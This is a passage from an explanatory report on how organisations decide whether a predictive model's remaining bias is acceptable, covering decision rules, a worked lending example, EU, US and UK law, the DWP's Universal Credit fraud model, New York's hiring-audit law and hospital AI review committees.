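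Withdrawing the model left applicants with caseworkers who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city had already measured the caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do, and could have used the results to correct the old process. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare system, but has postponed it several times.

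## Rules for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The certainty that Amsterdam demanded of its welfare model would rule out every model, so an organisation that ever wants to deploy one needs a different rule. Laws, standards and company policies mostly draw on four:

- A fixed limit: deploy only if the disparity stays within a set number.
- Balancing: deploy if the benefits outweigh all the costs, including harm to the people affected.
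- The LDA rule: do not deploy a model while a workable less discriminatory alternative exists.
- The replacement rule: deploy if the model is fairer than the process it replaces.

### One lender, different verdicts

Suppose a lender's staff decide loan applications by hand, and the lender is considering a new model. The developers have also built a fairer alternative that earns 1% less profit. Each year 10,000 people from the affected group apply, and all three processes approve 50% of the comparison group.

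| | Manual process | Model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Approved from the affected group | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,550 |
| Annual profit | $9.0 million | $10.0 million | $9.9 million |

With this many applicants, the model's true ratio is probably between 0.81 and 0.87, so chance does not affect the verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 0.80 | Deploy the model |
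| Fixed limit of 0.90 | Reject the model, but the alternative passes |
| Balancing, counting only the lender's own costs | Deploy the model, unless the alternative would save over $100,000 in expected legal and reputational costs |
| Balancing, counting everyone's costs | Deploy the alternative if each extra approval is worth more than $286 to the applicant |
| LDA rule | Deploy the alternative, if a 1% loss of profit is tolerable |
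| Replacement rule | Deploy the model |

Two executives could agree on every figure and still reach opposite decisions. An organisation should therefore choose its rule and its tolerance for lost profit before it sees the results.

### A fixed limit

A fixed limit is hard to renegotiate because the organisation sets it in advance. Staff can check in minutes whether a model meets it, and an executive cannot relax it for the sake of a profitable quarter. A fairness team without a veto can also cite the limit when it objects to a deployment.

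But a limit doesn't account for what happens if the organisation rejects the model. Suppose the lender's limit is 0.90 and nobody has built the alternative. The lender must then reject the model at 0.84 and keep the manual process at 0.80, which refuses 200 more people a year from the group the limit is meant to protect. If the limit is 0.80, the model passes and the lender has no reason to look for the alternative, which would approve 350 more people at little cost. The usual limits are also conventions from hiring and lending, and may not be right for welfare or policing.

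Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used for hiring, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits, to reduce its risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Because the provider chooses the thresholds and makes the judgement, two lenders could lawfully apply quite different limits.

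These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move the date for these uses to December 2, 2027. That would leave approvers about a year from now to prepare. The Act generally exempts a private company's system already in service when the duties start to apply, unless the company later significantly changes its design. A lender could therefore have a reason to deploy early and then put off a redesign that would reduce a disparity.

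### Balancing costs and benefits

Balancing is the only one of the four rules that includes everything: the people a model helps, the people it harms, the money involved, and the consequences of doing nothing. An approver who uses it can accept a large disparity when the harm is trivial and reject a small one when the harm is severe.

In the lender's case, the alternative costs $100,000 a year and approves 350 more people, or about $286 for each. But suppose 40 of the 350 default and each ends up $2,000 worse off, a total of $80,000. The other 310 must then gain more than $581 each for the alternative to be worthwhile. That is quite possible, since each borrower in the earlier example lost about $935 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate.

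Somebody has to choose these values, usually someone who works for the organisation that profits. An executive who thinks a loan is worth $500 to an applicant will reject the alternative, while one who thinks it is worth $700 will adopt it, and neither figure is easy to refute. An approver can therefore use balancing to justify almost any decision, unless they write down the values and let others challenge them.

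Asking the public would not produce a single set of weights for bias and accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 US adults about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Some participants had to choose between two flawed systems, such as a hiring system that strongly favoured one group but was otherwise correct and one that favoured nobody but was often wrong. Their preferences depended heavily on the setting. Many also regarded an unfair result as inaccurate, so they did not see fairness and accuracy as separate things to trade off.

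The survey is only a rough guide to how people weigh discrimination. Its hiring example favoured brunettes, and people might have tolerated less bias if it had involved race. The researchers also removed the neutral option after a pilot, so participants with no preference had to pick a side.

#### The US framework and the UK duties

The best-known US standard is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. One step is to decide whether a system achieves its purpose and whether "development or deployment should proceed". NIST also advises organisations to document the remaining risks for buyers and users, and to stop if severe harm is already occurring. In July 2025 the White House recommended revising the framework to remove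 references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

UK law requires balancing. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Homer*, a 2012 age discrimination case, the UK Supreme Court held that a proportionate measure must be both appropriate and reasonably necessary. The balancing test therefore includes part of the less discriminatory alternative (LDA) rule, because an organisation would struggle to show that a model is reasonably necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim.

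Public bodies also have the public sector equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They can accept a disparity after considering it properly, but they cannot avoid finding out whether one exists. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court ruled this way even though it had no clear evidence that the software was biased. It also did not accept that having an officer check each match was enough, partly because people make mistakes too.

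Both UK duties are now in force. Under the equality duty, a public body has a legal problem if it has not tested the model for bias on a protected characteristic, even if a test would have found none.

### No deployment while a fairer model exists

The LDA rule doesn't require a lender to remove every disparity, only those it could avoid at a reasonable cost. In the example, the lender refused 350 extra people to protect 1% of its profit, and it would struggle to justify that to them.

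The rule's weak point is the word "workable". A lender that insists on matching the model's profit exactly would reject the alternative and deploy the model, but with a tolerance of 1% it would have to reach the opposite decision. Upstart and its monitor argued for years without agreeing on when an alternative performs well enough. The rule also rewards lenders for not looking for alternatives, unless it comes with a duty to search. It sets no limit on disparity either, so a lender may deploy a model with an AIR of 0.60 if that is the best available.

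#### What US law still requires

The rule comes from the last step of US disparate impact law, which now depends on the type of loan and the state:

- For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act applies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it covers disparate impact.
- For other credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, does not resolve whether the Act itself prohibits it, as Black and colleagues point out. Lower courts have consistently found that it does, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.
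- State law may apply as well, as Earnest found in Massachusetts.

The Act protects lenders that follow the regulator's official rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down. A lender sued over a personal loan model could therefore try to rely on the new rule. That defence may not cover disparate impact, because a rule that no longer mentions it may not count as permission to cause it.

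Fair lending law also has a gap that predates these changes. Black and colleagues note that it covers institutions that provide credit directly to consumers but not, for instance, companies that sell credit scores. A lender that buys a score remains responsible for its own decisions, but the company that sold the score has no such duty, even though it could most easily reduce the disparity.

#### The case against disparate impact liability

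Opponents of this liability make four main arguments.

Opponents of disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act start with its text. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but it has no phrase about effects like those the Supreme Court relied on when it recognised disparate impact under the employment and housing laws. Opponents argue that Congress would have included one if it had wanted to prohibit neutral practices because of their results.

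Critics of disparate impact law make a constitutional argument that the law should treat people as individuals. They say disparate impact law requires discrimination that other laws forbid, because a company that can be liable for unequal results has to look at the race of the people it selects and change its practices until the numbers improve. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the employment provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales". President Trump similarly argued in an April 2025 executive order that the doctrine pushes businesses into "racial balancing".

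They also object that the doctrine can hold a lender that measures risk accurately responsible for differences in risk it did not create. Groups differ in age, education, wealth and where they live for reasons that have nothing to do with a particular lender. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in the 2015 housing case that nobody should presume discrimination whenever a neutral practice produces a racial disparity.

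Finally, they argue that a company can never be sure it is safe from a lawsuit, since most useful criteria affect some group more than others. It may abandon a good criterion or quietly adopt a quota because either is cheaper than being sued.

Defenders of an effects test for credit answer the textual argument by citing congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which they say show that Congress intended such a test. They answer the argument about causes by saying that a disparity alone does not make a lender liable. In housing cases, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity.

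The argument about causes is strong against a fixed limit, which would hold a lender responsible for differences it did not create. It is much weaker against the LDA rule, which covers only the disparity the lender could have avoided. The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. A developer who searches for a model with a smaller racial disparity is choosing partly by racial results, even though the finished model treats any two applicants with the same data identically. Courts would have to decide whether that distinction is enough to make the search constitutional, and a lender's lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

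An organisation can adopt the LDA rule as its own policy even where the law doesn't require it, though in the US it would need legal advice on how to search for alternatives.

### Fairer than what it replaces

Cowgill and colleagues found that managers who read about AI bias became more willing to keep a human process with larger disparities. The replacement rule guards against that mistake. In the example, each year the lender delays deployment to perfect a model already at 0.84, it refuses 200 people whom the model would have approved.

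NIST advises in its framework that managing the risks of a system that replaces human decisions requires some baseline for comparison, but warns that this is difficult because AI and people do tasks differently. US federal agencies can use similar reasoning to waive a safeguard because following it would increase overall risk. Being fairer than the old process is not a complete defence under any of the laws described here.

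The main objection is that the worse the lender's staff have treated a group, the more disparity the rule allows in the model. The lender could also deploy the model at 0.84 and ignore an alternative at 0.91 that was ready on the same day. Once the model is in place, it becomes the new baseline, and each later version needs to be only slightly better.

The rule also requires good records of the old process, which many organisations lack. If the lender measured the manual process and the model on separate samples of 1,000 applicants per group, the difference between 0.80 and 0.84 would be less than one standard deviation, so the lender could not tell which was fairer. Testing both on the same applicants, as Amsterdam did in its pilot, would help.

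"Fairer" can also be ambiguous when a model moves the disadvantage from one group to another. The people affected may not accept the comparison either. Participants in Bosri and colleagues' survey preferred a human decision-maker in three of the four settings, valuing context and judgement that a model would miss. An organisation could meet the replacement rule and still face complaints from the people it was trying to help.

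### Using the rules together

An approver can use more than one of these rules because they suit different decisions. The replacement rule is good for deciding whether to leave the current process, and the LDA rule for deciding which model should take over. A fixed limit works better as a trigger for a search for alternatives than as an automatic refusal. The approver then needs balancing only to decide whether the best available option does enough good to justify the remaining disparity.

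Following this order, the lender would choose the alternative. It is fairer than the manual process and earns $900,000 more, so choosing it is a sacrifice only compared with the model that nobody has deployed yet. Without the alternative, the lender would choose the model at 0.84 and have a duty to keep looking for an alternative.

### How the DWP struck its balance

Few organisations publish their reasons for accepting a disparity. The DWP did so in July 2025 for its Universal Credit advances model. The DWP weighed these factors alongside its statistics:

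- The size of the fraud problem. It paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and estimated that between £0 and £60 million went to fraud and error.
- The alternatives to machine learning. Doing nothing would let fraudsters take public money, while demanding evidence from everyone would slow down every legitimate claimant.
- The safeguards, mainly that an employee makes each decision and that a refused claimant can apply again.
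- The effect on legitimate claimants, a median delay of one day.
- The model's performance. It was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random control sample.

The department was under pressure to act. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, auditors had qualified its accounts for a 37th year because of fraud and error.

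#### The two measures

"Risking disparity" compares how often the model marks requests from different groups as high risk. "Outcome disparity" compares how often employees refuse the requests marked high risk. The department counts each refusal as a correct referral, so outcome disparity compares the model's precision across groups.

The department considers the result good if both ratios point the same way. If the model refers one group more often and is also right about that group more often, it is probably following the fraud. If it refers a group more often but is right less often, something may be wrong. The results were:

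| Group (compared with) | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

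The department calls any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable". It concluded that the model was working well for younger claimants, couples and people with an illness, but "not working as effectively as we would expect" for older claimants. It advised caution about people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data.

The department describes the nationality result inconsistently. In one place it calls the chance of a correct referral "equivalent" for both groups, which fits a ratio of 0.97 that is not statistically significant. But its conclusion lists non-UK nationals among the groups with a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals.

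#### What the test can miss

Two ratios can point the same way and still hide a heavier burden on innocent people. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group, and 30 of those 100 referrals are correct. The department's ratios would then imply:

| Group | Referred | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 66 | 161 |
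| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 49 | 231 |
| Couples | 83 | 6 | 77 |

The department rates the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. But in this example the model wrongly refers couples slightly more often than single claimants, and finds a fifth as much fraud among them. It wrongly refers couples more often whenever more than about 21% of its referrals of single claimants are correct. Per 10,000 requests, the model also wrongly refers more than twice as many non-UK nationals as UK nationals, even though its precision is nearly equal for the two groups.

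The department has withheld the scale of the model's use, but the figure for the oldest claimants limits how many requests it could have referred. No group's referral rate can exceed 100%, so if the model referred people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, it referred at most about 2% of the younger group. The other age ratios imply that it referred no more than about 4% of all requests.

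Few people face the check and the typical delay is short, which supports the department's claim that the harm is limited. But referring so few requests also limits the benefit. If the control sample was representative of all requests, a model that refers 4% of them and is 2.9 times as effective as random selection finds about 12% of the fraudulent requests (2.9 × 4%). The other 88% or so go undetected unless other controls catch them.

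#### One protected characteristic

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counted age as the only protected characteristic in the analysis and classed nationality, illness and couple status as unprotected. A year earlier, it had described nationality, disability and marital status as protected too. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found significant disparities for "all the protected characteristics analysed", which covered those three and age.

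The change is reasonable for illness and couples, since an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability and a couple claiming together may not be married. It is hard to defend for nationality, because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race as including nationality. The ratio of 2.27 therefore appears to concern a protected characteristic. Some differences in treatment by nationality are lawful because other legislation requires them, but the department did not rely on that in its assessment. If it misclassified nationality, it may have given too little legal weight to its largest well-measured disparity after age.

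#### "Reasonable and proportionate"

The department found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model while retraining it. It described retraining as part of normal maintenance.

The assessment mentions "measurable savings" but gives no amount. That December, in a letter to the MPs who oversee public spending, the department's most senior official put the direct saving at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is roughly £700 per refusal, and at most £1.7 million a year from a programme that pays out £800 million.

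Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more. In 2020 auditors reported around 100,000 fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. Fraud has probably fallen since then, but the department does not check a random sample of advances to measure it precisely, and nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the model.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department also did not clarify whether the savings exceeded what it had spent on the model. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the department's wider plans for the technology, with spending of about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics and the aim of saving £6.1 billion by 2030–31.

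The conclusion may still be right, because a one-day delay for a small share of claimants is a modest harm that even a modest saving could outweigh. But the department did not publish the number of people wrongly referred or the net saving, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation.

#### The verdict under the other rules

A ratio of 2.27 is far outside the department's range, so using that range as a fixed limit would have ruled out the model. The department used the range only to decide which disparities deserved attention.

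The department barely addressed the question the LDA rule would have raised, which is whether a less discriminatory alternative to the model was available. The DWP's entry in the public register of algorithms has a field for alternatives considered, and the department wrote there that its other fraud controls are "complementary rather than alternatives". The entry does not mention comparing versions of the model to find one with smaller disparities. The department expected retraining to reduce the disparities, which suggests it thought a fairer version was achievable.

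Under the replacement rule, the model counts as fairer if the approver cares more about keeping burdens small than keeping them equal. Previously, every claimant had to attend an appointment before getting an advance, so the referral ratio was 1 for every group. The model made the burden less equal but much lighter for almost everyone.

#### The critics' reply

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise "questions about the proportionality of that tool". The objection is strong because the department's case relied on the size of the fraud problem and the model's effectiveness against it. Selman had earlier criticised the department for a "hurt first, fix later" approach, because it used the model without analysing most protected characteristics.

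Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and treated the lack of data as an excuse. The department answers that its safeguards protect every claimant whatever their characteristics. The ruling against South Wales Police makes that answer risky, because the court did not accept human checks as a substitute for looking for bias. But the department has a better defence than the police had, because it looked for usable data and proxies, published what it found, and explained the gaps.

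Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* demands a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. This would put the burden of proof on the department, which has most of the information. But if the department halted the tool and went back to appointments for everyone, many more legitimate claimants would wait for money they need urgently, including the older and foreign claimants whom the campaigners want to protect. Random checks at the present rate would spread the burden of checks evenly but find about a third as much fraud.

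The IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights, saw more of the evidence than the campaigners did and was satisfied with the safeguards. The department classified the details, so the IMA cannot publish them, and its assurance does little to settle the argument.

#### What happened after the assessment

The department promised to retrain the model and remeasure the disparities. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an "effectiveness assessment" would describe the retraining and the changes. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on that assessment is dated July 10, and the Public Accounts Committee published it on September 3. A retrained model could be more effective at finding fraud and still refer non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate of UK nationals, so the department's promise should be judged by whether the ratios for age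 and nationality have moved towards 1.

In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), included none of these figures. The minister said the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", which is consistent with the advances model only if an employee's check before payment does not count as an investigation.

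The department is now testing AI for a more intrusive kind of check. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19 that a model would help choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In these reviews, the department asks people for documents showing that their claim is correct. Big Brother Watch expects more than two million people to be reviewed by the end of the decade, and one man told the group that the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain". The department justified the advances model partly on the grounds that it caused a delay of only one day. It would need to weigh the harms and benefits again for the review model, because the same disparity in referrals would do more harm.

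## Whether reviews before deployment catch real harm

Saying that a review "catches" harm can mean that reviewers detect a problem, that someone acts on what they found, or that fewer people are harmed as a result. A review helps the people a model affects only if all three happen.

Suppose an organisation reviews 100 models that would each treat some group unfairly. Reviewers detect the problem in 60, executives act on 30 of those, and the action prevents the harm in 18. If better tests raised detection to 90, but executives acted on the same share of detected problems and their actions worked equally often, the review would prevent harm in only 27.

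The cases covered so far failed at different points. British police found bias in their face-matching software and made a change to address it, but reversed the change within a month. Upstart's monitor found a fairer model, but the company rejected the standard the monitor had used to judge that model acceptable. Amsterdam found bias in its pilot and stopped, leaving applicants with caseworkers who had biases of their own.

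### Why harm reduction is hard to show

No published study appears to compare the harm from models that needed a sign-off with the harm from similar models that did not. The existing evidence is mostly about whether reviews find problems and whether people act on them.

It is hard to know how often reviews catch real harm, partly because models stopped before launch leave few records. A company that abandons a model has no affected customers to count and little reason to publish what it found. Models that fail in public get plenty of attention, so news coverage makes reviews look worse than they are. People who run review programmes probably overstate how well reviews work.

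Fair comparison groups are also rare, because organisations send their riskiest models to the fullest review. Suppose 30% of high-risk models and 4% of low-risk models would have a serious disparity without a review. If only the high-risk models get a full review, and it halves their rate, 15% of the reviewed models will have a serious disparity, against 4% of the others. A simple comparison would suggest that the review causes harm, even though it works well.

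An organisation could test whether full reviews reduce harm by assigning medium-risk models at random to a full review or a lighter check, then measuring their disparities a year later. If 10% of the lightly checked models and 5% of the fully reviewed ones had a serious disparity, the organisation would need about 430 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most lenders and agencies have far fewer, but there are enough at a company that assesses as many products as Microsoft.

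Mortgage lending may offer another way to test whether reviews catch harm. As Black and colleagues explain, US law requires institutions to disclose information about individual mortgages, so researchers can see outcomes that are secret in most other fields. Researchers could compare lenders with strong and weak review programmes if lenders were willing to describe those programmes.

### New York's compulsory audits

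The most closely studied review requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports an adverse impact ratio (AIR) for each sex and racial group, which compares that group with the most selected group.

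The law therefore requires a review before use but sets no passing score. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 may keep using it once the figure is on its website. Any action has to come from applicants who avoid the employer, lawyers who sue it, or a vendor that would rather fix its product than have the figure published.

#### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for less skilled jobs.

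These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

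In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Some of that software would fall outside the law, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

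#### What the audits detected

Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. These results are compatible because one audit can report dozens of ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, as in the smaller collection, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would have at least one below 0.80.

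The favourable figures are probably a biased sample. In a companion study, auditors said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

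An employer can have good financial reasons to hide a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. If the auditors are right, some reviews did find a disparity, and the employers kept it secret.

Other audits could not have detected much. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

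selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 45% of the 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of the most selected group, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their race. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected them instead, the ratio would be 1.08.

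On this calculation, the true value could be below 0.80 for 70% of the published ratios. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document employers may present as proof of fairness.

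About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. The law allows this when there are too few records, but at least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores will look fair across groups even if the tool is biased. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

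The required measure can miss a disparity even when the data are good. For tools that score people, the auditor compares the share of each group above the median score, but an employer may interview only those near the top. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 5%, and that group includes 7% of the men and 3% of the women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

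#### Who checked the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. These were possible breaches of the law's requirements, not findings that a tool discriminated.

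Complaints were also unlikely to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

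The Comptroller's method is useful for testing any review programme. A second team examines the same cases without relying on the first team's conclusions, and how many more problems it finds gives a minimum estimate of how many the first team missed. In this case, the first team missed at least 16 of the 17 potential problems. An organisation could do the same with a sample of its own approved models at modest cost.

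#### Did hiring become fairer?

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The law was supposed to help applicants make informed choices, but trained students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding a report. None of the reports they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

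Comparing audits from different years may not show whether a tool improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but the reports generally did not identify the version of the tool, and some of the later ones seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. A better ratio in 2024 could mean the vendor had fixed the tool, or only that the auditor had used different applicants.

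One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still uses them elsewhere. Whether this reduced harm depends on what replaced the tools, since human recruiters can discriminate too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

Local Law 144 is weak evidence against sign-off in general, because the city left out most of what makes a review effective. Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, no audit result prevents them from using a tool, and the regulator barely checked compliance. The law is much stronger evidence that an organisation gains little from requiring only an audit.

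### Hospitals test more, but publish few outcomes

US hospitals increasingly test their models for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey covering 2,562 hospitals. Among those using machine learning or other predictive models, the share that tested all or most of them for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, and the share that tested all or most for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

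The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and answering was voluntary. Small and rural hospitals were less likely to reply. Huang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but only using characteristics they could measure. The survey also shows only how many hospitals run a test, not how good the tests are or what the hospitals do with the results.

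The share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. Such a hospital may still be able to detect a disparity, but it would struggle to get anyone to correct it.

#### What review committees stopped

A few hospital systems have published counts from their review committees. By 2022, the committee at UW Health had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and the refusal of one model that performed too poorly to use, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. UC Davis Health had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some on condition that a pilot succeeded. Duke Health's framework covered 52 models when its creators described it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical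 Algorithm Oversight* explains that an expert group reviews, approves and manages these models.

| Hospital system | Models | Not approved or not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| UW Health | 10 deployments and 1 refusal | 1 |
| UC Davis Health | 20 evaluated | 6, which may include models still under review |
| Duke Health | 52 covered by the framework | Not part of the published count |

These committees sometimes withhold approval, so they are not pure formalities. But none of the counts is evidence that a committee stopped a model because of bias, or that patients were better off.

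A low refusal rate is also hard to interpret. The committee may approve almost anything, or developers may fix their models before submitting them because they know what the committee will ask. A hospital could distinguish these explanations by recording each model's disparities when developers submit it and again when the committee approves it. If the disparities shrink, the review is leading developers to improve their models, even if the committee never refuses one.

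As evidence that its monitoring works, UW Health cites models it has replaced with better versions and models it has retired because they were no longer useful. One retired model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary when the hospital increased its regular staffing. Retiring it shows that someone was paying attention after launch, which is valuable, but doesn't show that the monitoring catches harmful models.

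The committee also admits that it may not know about every model. It is confident that it sees models built in-house and those that vendors sell as algorithms. But it may miss AI inside a larger product that the vendor does not market as an algorithm, and the review would then not catch any problems in that AI.

#### Do the corrections work on patients?

When a committee sends a model back to correct a disparity, patients benefit only if the correction works in practice. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reviewed 35 studies of such corrections, and 85% of the studies reported a reduction in bias. But all 35 analysed past records, and none tested a correction in a real clinical setting. The review covers research up to November 2022, so it would not include newer trials.

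Amsterdam's corrected welfare model also looked good on past records, then showed different biases with live applicants. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to patients. A committee that requires a correction should also ask for a new silent evaluation.

Research on AI governance in hospitals has produced far more proposals than tests. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* identified 19 governance frameworks in 15 articles and 4 reports, and only six of those 19 documents came from primary studies. A hospital that adopts one of these frameworks is mostly relying on expert opinion about how a review should work.

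### Experiments on people who check AI advice

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the related question of whether a person who checks each recommendation will correct a discriminatory AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one that its designers had made fair.

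Participants followed the fair and discriminatory systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, using simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they shifted towards whichever group the AI favoured, and when the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

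In both experiments, participants reviewed single outputs, so the results do not show how well an approver would judge a whole model. Unlike the participants, an approver can see selection rates for whole groups.

The experiments are still relevant to sign-off because approvers often accept a disparity on the grounds that staff will check each output, as DWP did with its benefits model. The results suggest that approvers should not rely much on these checks to catch bias unless the organisation has tested them. A simple test is to insert deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the staff reject.

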